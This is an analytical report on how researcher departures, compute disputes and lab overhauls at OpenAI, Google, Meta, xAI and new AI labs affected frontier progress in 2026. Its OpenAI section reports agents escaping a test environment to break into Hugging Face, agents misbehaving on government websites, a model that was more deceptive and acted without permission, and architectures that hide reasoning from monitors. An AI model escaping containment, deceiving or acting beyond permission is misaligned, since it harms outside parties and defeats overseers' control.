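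The record is therefore consistent with losses of anywhere from nothing to several months. To narrow this range, we would need to know what Sutskever, Murati and the others would have done had they stayed. Some of them may have been more productive elsewhere. Schulman spent only about six months at Anthropic before joining Murati's startup, Thinking Machines Lab, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, so any help he gave Anthropic was probably brief.

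### Compute disputes as a cause of exits

Two of OpenAI's best-known departures followed arguments about compute. In July 2023, the company set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had been struggling for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). About half a dozen people then told Fortune that the team never came close to getting its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

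In the example lab, moving 20% of experiment compute to work that did nothing for capabilities would slow capabilities research by about 11%, more than losing several star researchers would. But OpenAI promised only a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, and its compute was growing fast. At 2.6-fold growth a year, the rate assumed in Kwa's model, the promised amount would have been only about 3% of OpenAI's compute two years later. The refusals may therefore have mattered most in the first year, when chips were scarcest and the team was trying to get started.

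Tworek's dispute was about which research would lead to general AI. He wanted to work on continuous learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising than Tworek's approach. Wired's sources also said the company sided with Pachocki, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI VP of research Jerry Tworek is leaving*.

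The Financial Times spoke to ten current and former OpenAI employees and heard the same complaint from several people. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and these people said that those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected their account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute. Both accounts could be right if foundational research includes finding better ways to train language models, because it could then take most of the compute while researchers with other ideas got too little.

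Some exits seem to have had causes other than compute. The Irish Times links two other departures to the same change of strategy, but people familiar with Andrea Vallone's exit said she had an "impossible" task protecting users who became attached to ChatGPT, and the economist Tom Cunningham reportedly felt that research was turning into promotion. When several founders and staff of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI in January 2026, Fortune (2026) named access to large computing clusters as a possible reason, though a former OpenAI researcher thought it was more about money.

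The reallocation that preceded Tworek's resignation matters more to forecasters than the resignation itself. Whether it delayed general AI depends on whether Tworek or Pachocki was right about the science. Tworek believes that general AI requires continuous learning and multimodal perception, and still expected it by 2029. If he is right, OpenAI improved its products in 2025 partly by neglecting research it would need later, but it may instead have stopped using scarce chips on a worse idea, as Pachocki's view implies. Competition from Anthropic and Google helped force the choice, so it may have sped up the next model while slowing research on what comes after it.

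### Whether losing cautious staff removes the brakes

Many of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 worked on safety. Besides Leike and Schulman, Fortune (2024) named seven researchers who had left by August, and by then more than half of the staff focused on the safety of general AI had gone, as Obsolete recounts. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May. In October it disbanded the team that advised on readiness for general AI, whose leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and wrote that no frontier lab was ready. If safety staff slow a lab down, OpenAI should have moved faster after they left.

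A change of that kind is hard to find, partly because the company's internal checks were already weak. The board members who fired Altman had learned of a breach of the company's protocols for approving releases. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that Altman hadn't told the board about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Leike's complaint was also about the years when he still worked there. Cautious staff who are losing most of their arguments don't slow a lab much, so it can't speed up much when they leave.

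OpenAI then lost another group of safety leaders in mid-2026. The Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his exit in July, and that Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission, and the ethicist Chloé Bakalar left at about the same time. The company had also been moving safety researchers into the teams that build its models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that this could help them catch problems earlier, but could leave nobody independent enough to object to a release.

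OpenAI then publicly slowed its own work more than it ever had before. In July, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused training. In August, it slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. On 28 September, it paused the training of its newest models again after agents misbehaved on US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission.

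The slowdown evidently didn't depend on Heidecke or Leike being there. A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in how labs thought about scaling safely. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general. A stronger safety team might have prevented the incident, in which case losing cautious staff caused the slowdown, though very indirectly.

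Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also counts against the idea that having many cautious researchers automatically slows a lab down. Anthropic had brought together such researchers over five years, several of them from OpenAI. Yet when OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this reversal of roles. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had just had the worse accident.

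The firings of October 2026 are a better example of how a lab might lose a restraint on its AI development. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said the company fired him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni reported a similar explanation, while Wang was told that she had opened an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. Neither side has published enough to establish why the three were fired.

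They had been arguing about recurrent depth, a design in which GPT-6 Astra passes information through some of its layers more than once before it writes each word. Researchers monitor AI agents largely by reading the reasoning that the models write down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that recurrent depth appears to make a model smarter and cheaper to run, but also to let it do more reasoning without writing it down. The three wanted frontier labs to stop making changes that reduce monitoring. Had they won, OpenAI would have had to give up some capability. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he worried about monitoring too.

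The firings could matter more for their effect on colleagues than for the loss of three people. In their letter, the researchers said the firings had discouraged others from speaking freely. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* reports that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, resigned later that month and criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

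A public resignation can also slow a lab down. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a general warning about the state of the world. Jacob Coxon, who left in September, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the main stage of training a model. He said more specifically that neither company was acting responsibly. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that two safety researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him about the danger, and that Marks said the most senior employees tended to be the most worried. Coxon's warning reached lawmakers. Amodei called for a slowdown that same month and Altman endorsed it, but Coxon's influence on this is uncertain because more than a thousand lab employees had already asked for a slowdown in July.

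By November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the strongest unreleased models might be too dangerous to release, according to Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. Some wanted training to stop altogether. The labs clearly still had cautious employees after the exits of 2024. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

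But keeping a model in-house doesn't necessarily slow research. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called Model 2, but its staff were already using it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI likewise planned to keep the base of GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further. In both cases, released models would improve more slowly than internal ones, so a forecaster who watched only releases would overestimate how much progress had slowed.

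Stopping or postponing training delays the next model for the lab as well as for its customers. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Anthropic put off pretraining a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. A long pause at both companies could delay frontier progress more than any of the resignations did, but only until another lab caught up with their unreleased models.

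## The Google record: merger, departures and the 2026 overhaul

Google's history of organisational shocks began with a merger, unlike OpenAI's, which began with a split. In April 2023, Google combined its two main AI research groups, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. Over the next three and a half years, the merged lab reached first place, fell well behind and recovered, while three of the four people who led its main project left.

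### Why Google merged its labs

Before the merger, several groups at Google were building large models separately. Jeff Dean told the podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that Brain had been working on language models while other teams in Brain and Google Research worked on multimodal ones. DeepMind had its own models, including Chinchilla and Flamingo. Dean wrote a one-page memo arguing that Google was "being stupid by fragmenting our resources", meaning its compute and its best people. He wanted everyone to build one multimodal model together. He named it Gemini, Latin for "twins", because the two labs were like twins coming together.

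Brain had added to the problem by giving researchers compute quotas. These suited a lab with many small ideas to test but made it hard to gather enough chips for one very large training run. The podcast's host told Dean that, according to someone who had worked at both companies, OpenAI would bet everything on one project while Google gave everybody a quota, and Dean somewhat agreed.

Pichai made the same case when he announced the merger, promising "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis became head of the new lab. Dean, who had been running Google's AI research, moved out of management and became chief scientist, according to two of the article's sources. Dean had therefore argued for a change that ended his management role, which makes his account of the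 waste more believable.

A year later, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the merger had helped accelerate the Gemini models. In the same note, he moved the remaining model-building teams from Google Research into DeepMind to concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place". The 2023 merger had therefore left some model building outside DeepMind.

Pichai had ordered the merger, so his verdict on it isn't independent. Neither is that of Gemini's four leaders, Dean, Shazeer, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, whom a DeepMind colleague interviewed to mark the launch of a new model (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*). Still, they explained why a merger might have made sense in 2023 and not earlier. Kavukcuoglu said that AI research had once been more academic, and that the speed of exploration had mattered more than how teams were organised.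 By the time of the merger, each model required a large, focused operation. Dean also acknowledged a drawback, saying that having big teams in London and California, eight hours apart, was "never a recipe for easy collaboration".

The example lab from earlier gives a rough upper limit on the merger's benefit. Splitting that lab into halves that shared nothing put each half nine or ten months behind, so joining two such halves should gain about as much. Brain and DeepMind can't have been that isolated, since they had the same owner and published much of their work. They also lost some time to the merger itself. The real gain was probably well under nine months.

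The merger also left Google with one set of priorities instead of two, which helps if those priorities are right. If a DeepMind engineer is correct that Google neglected coding in 2025 to protect search traffic and compete on chat, the mistake affected the company's whole AI effort. Two separate labs might have made different choices, though perhaps neither would have had enough compute to train a leading model.

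### From first place to a missing flagship

Google took about two years and seven months to get from the merger to the best model in the world. That model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025 and was good enough to cause OpenAI's "code red". The table shows Google's position on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times, so scores from different versions aren't comparable, but the rankings are still informative.

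| Date | Version of the index | Google's best model | Google's place | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | before 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (73) | joint first | GPT-5.2 (73) |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | close behind first | GPT-5.2 (50) |
| February 2026 | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (57) | first | Claude Opus 4.6 (53) |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | not among the leaders | outside the top three | Claude Fable 5 (60) |
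| October 2026 | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | first | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| November 2026 | 5 | Gemini 4 Neon (61) | third | Claude Fable 5.2 |

The website AIgazine reported the tie at 73. The top score then dropped to 50 in January, although no model had become worse. It dropped because Artificial Analysis had replaced three older tests with new ones, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* explains.

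In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index by four points and came first in six of its ten categories. But it already trailed two Claude models and GPT-5.2 on realistic tasks for AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. This weakness mattered because agents that write code were about to become the most important product in the industry.

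By April, Google knew it was behind. Its co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). In May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small, fast model focused mainly on coding, and Pichai said the next major model would follow in June.

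That model, which most people expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Reuters' sources said Google had delayed its flagship by two months after internal tests showed it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Axios reported in July that poor morale at DeepMind had contributed to the delay.

Kavukcuoglu later called the decision to give up on 3.5 Pro a tactical retreat. Google moved the compute to its smaller Flash models, according to HK01's *Google Gemini 4 年底突襲！換帥後的背水一戰 迎戰OpenAI GPT-6* (2026). It released four Flash models between May and September but no flagship. Google therefore had no leading model for most of the year, but it may have lost little research time if 3.5 Pro was a dead end.

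### The exits of 2026

Google was already losing well-known researchers before 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, known as Tibo, left in July 2024 after nine years and went on to lead Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. David Silver had set up his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, by November 2025.

The most prominent exits came in the summer of 2026. In June, Shazeer announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his startup's team back. Two days later, Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said that he was joining Anthropic. People who leave DeepMind often move to rival labs.

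On 5 August, Dean, Ghemawat, Le and Vinyals left to found Discovery Loop, and Kavukcuoglu replaced Hassabis as head of the lab. Of the four leaders who gave the joint interview about Gemini in May, only Kavukcuoglu was still at Google.

The overhaul continued what the merger had started. The next day, Google told staff that some teams would move from DeepMind to the parent company, according to Reuters' sources. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) describes control of AI passing from London to California. Kavukcuoglu had already moved there in 2025 to be closer to Google's leaders, particularly Brin, according to Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*. The shift to California reduced the time-zone problem Dean had complained about, but DeepMind lost more of its independence.

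These exits can't have started Google's decline. Brin was already urging staff to catch up in April, two months before Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index on 16 June, the top three models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if Shazeer had stopped work in May, Gemini 3.5 Pro would mostly have been finished by then. Dean and Vinyals were still at Google when the model missed its June release date.

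Some people may instead have left because Google had fallen behind. According to Axios, top researchers consider a company's chances of leading the field when they decide where to work. They also consider money. Anthropic and OpenAI were both about to go public, which gave new employees a chance of much larger gains than Google's shares could offer. So some people might have left even if Gemini had still been in first place.

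Earlier departures are harder to rule out as a cause of Google's trouble with coding. Sottiaux left almost two years before that trouble became obvious, and coding agents became one of OpenAI's strengths. But Google employed many other people who could have built a coding agent, and the evidence suggests that it started taking coding seriously too late.

### People, culture or chips

Two days after the overhaul, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the harshest analysis of what had gone wrong. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and would never lead again. They blamed the loss of key staff, a slow and timid culture, and Google's sales of compute to its competitors.

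SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI revenue and chip production to investors, and the article repeatedly advertises them. This gives the firm a commercial reason to attract attention, which a dramatic verdict does better than a cautious one. The article's main figures come from these products, so most readers can't check how the firm calculated them. The figures may still be right, since customers would presumably leave if they were often wrong.

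Kan and colleagues had told clients on 9 July that most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning researchers had recently left. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Labs use it heavily to teach models to write code and act as agents, the skills Gemini lacked.

Later events count against this explanation. Labs do most reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage that follows the main training run, and Google was still post-training Gemini 4 in September, after the specialists had left. Yet in October Gemini 4 Carbon came second only to Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate index of coding agents, an area where Google had historically done badly, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Either the people who stayed could do the work, or a better base model and more help from AI made up for the losses.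 Google might have done even better had the specialists stayed, but losing them evidently didn't cripple it.

Part of the case against Google's culture dates from before ChatGPT. Kan and colleagues say DeepMind had a chatbot a year earlier, but Google wouldn't release it for fear of disrupting its core business. They think this bureaucracy matters more than losing Dean or Shazeer, and that buying a neolab to replace them wouldn't help.

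Google's culture does not easily explain why the company did well in late 2025, badly in mid-2026 and well again that autumn. In February 2026, when Gemini led the index, Fortune (2026) described Google as returning to a "shipping culture", with Brin back at work and the two labs merged. Six months later, Kan and colleagues called much the same organisation painfully slow. Observers seem to infer a lab's culture from how well its latest model performs. A slow culture could still explain why Google took so long to respond once it knew that coding was the problem.

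The argument about compute is the most interesting because it includes numbers. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Kan and colleagues estimate that Anthropic is buying more than 20% of all TPUs that ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. This excludes the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents from Google's cloud division and the many more that Anthropic and Meta have agreed to rent. Because these are long contracts, DeepMind can't easily take the chips back. Meta and SpaceX also sell spare compute, but Kan and colleagues think they have kept the option of returning it to their own researchers.

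Google has an obvious reason to sell to competitors. SemiAnalysis puts Gemini's revenue at an annual rate of $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It expects Google's cloud division to be earning more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from TPU sales. Thomas Kurian, the division's head, has said that supplying a competitor is what a "platform company" naturally does.

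Losing 20% of its experiment compute would put the example lab about two months behind, but this is only a rough guide to Google's loss. Google's 20% is a share of the new chips it adds to a large existing stock, and some of those chips might not exist if Anthropic weren't paying for them. In July, Alphabet also raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, so DeepMind's supply was probably growing anyway.

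The new sales also came too late to explain a decline visible by April, because the estimate covers a period that began in July. Chips that Anthropic was already renting could have contributed earlier. But if compute was the main problem, we would expect Google to have been short of it in February too, when it was leading.

Even if the chip sales do slow Google, they may speed up the frontier. Anthropic had the top model on the index in June and again in November, so a chip that goes to Anthropic instead of DeepMind goes to a lab that is usually closer to the frontier and uses it for the same kind of research. For forecasts of general AI, Anthropic's gain therefore mostly offsets Google's loss.

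The engineer's explanation, that Google misjudged its priorities, fits the dates better than any of these. It accounts for why Google's model led on knowledge and reasoning in February but trailed as an agent, and why the decline began before the well-known departures. Pichai added a technical reason on Alphabet's July earnings call, saying that the next generation of models would need "much larger base models" and naming coding as an area to improve (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*, 2026). If Gemini 3.5 Pro was built on too small a base, reorganising that summer would not have fixed it.

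### What Gemini 4 can reveal about the overhaul

Google showed the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the overhaul. At first, only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Google said Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several tests. Bloomberg reported that some employees had found the model disappointing, which Google denied.

Carbon came four weeks later and scored 59 on the index, nine points more than Argon, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called the result a comeback. Google then released Hydrogen, a cheaper model, followed by Neon on 18 November. It also made Carbon generally available that month, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026).

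Carbon held first place for less than three weeks. Neon scored 61 at release, one point more than Carbon, and ranked third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It was also about 17% cheaper per task than Carbon.

Other rankings put Google higher or lower. Users of the website Arena compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Carbon, Argon and Neon in the top three places there in the last week of November, with Neon tied with Meta's Muse Wonder. On Arena's ranking for building web pages, Carbon came fourth and Neon fifth, behind three Claude models. All of these rankings leave out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping in-house, so Google may have been further behind in research than its position suggests.

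Work on the model behind Google's recovery began before the overhaul. Google replaced its lab's leader in August and had the top model in October, but Pichai had said on the July earnings call, two weeks before the overhaul, that the main training run for Gemini 4 was already under way. By then Google must have chosen the model's design, prepared the data and set aside the chips. Dean and Vinyals were still two of Gemini's leaders, so the model contains their work as well as Kavukcuoglu's.

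For the same reason, Gemini 4 can't show that losing Dean and Vinyals did no harm, though it does show that the remaining staff could finish a very large model within weeks of the departures. If the overhaul had severely disrupted the lab, post-training would probably have suffered, and Carbon would not have gained nine points on Argon in a month.

The date of the overhaul is also an imprecise marker of the change in leadership. Kavukcuoglu had already been taking over Gemini duties, so he was at least partly in charge during both the slump and the recovery. Dating the change to August would credit him with Gemini 4 and blame Hassabis for Gemini 3.5 Pro, although both men were involved in both models.

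Google did change how it releases models. In September, Kavukcuoglu said that the company would release an early version of Gemini 4 as soon as it was ready and then improve it quickly, according to Infobae's *El nuevo jefe de Google DeepMind avanza que Gemini 4 llegará* (2026). Some of the apparent speed of four models in seven weeks therefore comes from showing unfinished work sooner. A more cautious Google might have skipped Argon and released only Carbon, which would have delayed the first Gemini 4 by four weeks without changing the research. The overhaul may not have caused this change in policy, since Google was already planning monthly releases in July.

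Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that AI models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that this was behind Gemini's recent leap, as reported by Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. This may well explain why Google is moving faster than it did a year ago. It explains less well why Google caught up, because Anthropic and OpenAI also use AI in their research and had better coding models for most of 2026.

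To judge the overhaul, forecasters will need a model that Google designed and began training after August 2026. If the effect takes 14 to 18 months to appear, as any harm from OpenAI's 2024 departures may have done, it would show up between October 2027 and February 2028. Faster research could bring that forward. Until then, a good or bad Gemini release will mostly reflect decisions Google made while Hassabis was still running the lab.

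## Meta, xAI and the new labs: gathering talent and losing founders

By November 2026, Google's overhaul was too recent to judge, but Meta had been running a rebuilt AI lab for 17 months. Meta had spent heavily to hire researchers away from other companies. Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, had lost all 11 of his co-founders.

### Meta's attempt to buy talent

Meta began its hiring drive after the failure of Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025 that critics widely panned (Fortune, 2026). Meta had also given Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, a version specially tuned to please those users. The standard version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). On the Artificial Analysis index of the time, the larger Llama 4 model scored 50, three points below a DeepSeek model, so Meta was not hopelessly behind.

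In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta then offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. The newsletter *AI Roundup 129* mentions a New York Times report that Meta also competed on compute, offering potential recruits 30,000 chips for their own research.

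Meta also lost Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, who left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI that learns how the world works. LeCun doesn't think language models will lead to human-level AI, so his exit probably did little harm to Meta's next language model.

That model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang's team had spent nine months on it. Meta said it had rebuilt its AI software and infrastructure "from the ground up" in that time, according to Ynetnews' *Meta unveils Muse Spark AI model to regain ground*. VentureBeat reports that Muse Spark scored 52 on a version of the index on which Llama 4 scored 18. The table compares Meta's later models with the leader at the time.

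| Date (2026) | Meta's model | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark (52) | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 (57) | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 (51) | Claude Fable 5 (60) | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 (54) | Claude Opus 5 (61) | 7 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full (56) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | 2 |
| November | Muse Wonder (44) | Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 21 |

The October scores come from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the*, and the leader's November score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The gaps are only roughly comparable because they come from different versions of the index.

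The gap grew to 21 points in November because the index changed and Anthropic released a stronger model, not because Meta's models had become worse. In October, the standard Muse Wonder was six points behind Claude Opus 5.5. The new version of the index put the same two models 14 points apart. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2, which scored seven points more than Opus 5.5. The November score also leaves out Muse Wonder Full, which had scored four points more than the standard model in October. About 60% of the new index comes from tests in which a model works as an agent, according to the weights in Raschka (2026), so Meta may have been further behind in that kind of work than the older index suggested.

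Meta took about ten months from Wang's arrival to release a competitive model, and about 16 months to come within two points of the leader on the index then in use. Anthropic had taken about three years to catch up with OpenAI, but Meta started with far more money and chips. It planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending on AI for 2026, nearly twice the previous year's total, according to Ubiratã Online. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Because Meta hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new researchers.

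Other labs caught up at about the same time without a hiring drive like Meta's. In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model that scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Six weeks later, six labs did (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Two of the newcomers, Moonshot and Z AI, are Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 when Meta's best model scored 51. In August, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, a small model that scored 52 (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026), only two points below Meta's best model at the time. A company that overhauls its lab after an unusually bad model will also tend to do better next time, whatever it changes.

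The hiring drive probably helped Meta catch up sooner, but it didn't put Meta in the lead. It may even have slightly delayed general AI by moving some researchers to Meta from labs more likely to build it first. That effect was probably temporary for some of them, since several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios.

### How xAI did without its founders

Three of xAI's 11 co-founders had left by the end of 2025, and the other eight left in the first three months of 2026. Greg Yang left in January, Jimmy Ba, Tony Wu and Toby Pohlen in February, and Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang in March, according to AI Directory (2026). The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reports that the last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen.

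Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February, valuing it at $250 billion. Musk then reorganised xAI's staff into four product areas (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). In March, he announced a rebuild, writing that xAI "was not built right first time around" (Fortune, 2026). By May, a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, was running xAI (Wayt, *SpaceX and xAI*, 2026).

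Some of the founders may have left because xAI was already struggling. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* links the February exits to reported tensions over the performance of xAI's models. Money is another possible reason. After the merger, eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* predicted that more founders would cash in their shares.

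The company's models improved anyway. Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, just over three months after the last founder left. It scored 54, which was 16 points above Grok 4.3 and ahead of Google's best model but six points behind the leader, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026). In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis' separate index of agentic work, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

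These results rule out an immediate collapse but not a slower decline. Kroiss led pretraining until March, so Grok 4.5 may well include his work. It also benefited from tens of thousands of Nvidia's newest chips. If the harm takes 14 to 18 months to show, as it may have at OpenAI, it would appear between May and September 2027.

By November, xAI seemed to be falling behind. Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. This is believable because he had an incentive to claim the opposite. His prediction that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months is less credible because he gave no test results. Anthropic had also released the stronger Fable 5.2 the day before, so matching Opus 5.5 would no longer put xAI level with the leader.

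The founders' exits are only one possible reason for the gap. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, xAI had also replaced much of its software for reinforcement learning and running models with new code in C and C++, partly with help from engineers at SpaceX's satellite internet business. A rewrite on that scale could delay a model by months even at a lab that had kept all its staff. But xAI might have needed the rewrite because the people who understood the old code had left, in which case the exits indirectly caused some of the delay.

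The studies of scientists' deaths suggested that a lab of 1,000 researchers gives up about 1% of its research effort with each star scientist it loses. At that rate, losing 11 founders would put xAI about two months behind its old schedule. The delay would be longer if xAI had fewer researchers or if the founders had directed most of its experiments. Musk stayed and kept control of xAI's priorities, so its case is much better evidence about the effects of losing senior scientists than about those of losing the person in charge.

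### What the neolabs have to work with

People who leave frontier labs increasingly start their own. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* compares six of these new labs, all trying to reach general AI or automate research.

| Neolab | Founder and previous employer | Money raised | Staff and compute | Released model and index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | about $8 billion | about 50 staff; priority access to Nvidia's next chips | none |
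| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI | over $2 billion | at least a gigawatt from Nvidia, starting in early 2027 | Inkling, 41 at release and about 25 on the new index |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, DeepMind | about $4.6 billion | about 230 staff; rents chips for $150 million a month | Beam 1.0, 30 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, DeepMind | $1.1 billion | a large Nvidia cluster on Google's cloud | none |
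| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | about $1 billion | far less compute than the others expect to have | none |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | first round not yet complete | Google is an investor and supplies cloud computing | none |

The five new labs that have completed a funding round have raised about $17 billion between them. That is an enormous sum for start-ups, but it is roughly what Meta planned to spend on AI infrastructure every seven weeks in 2026. FutureSearch's central estimates for all six labs add up to 1.7 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2028. OpenAI's Stargate project alone is building towards 10 gigawatts.

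Neolabs have therefore spread researchers much more widely than compute. This limits the damage to the researchers' old labs, which lose people but keep their chips, but it also limits what the researchers can do elsewhere. FutureSearch doesn't expect any of the six to have a frontier model before 2031, and their released models are still far behind. Beam 1.0 came out in October 2026 with a score of 30, when the fifth-best model had 54. In November, Meta's cheapest model, Muse Ember, scored 36, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). That was about 11 points more than Inkling, even though Meta built Ember for repetitive tasks.

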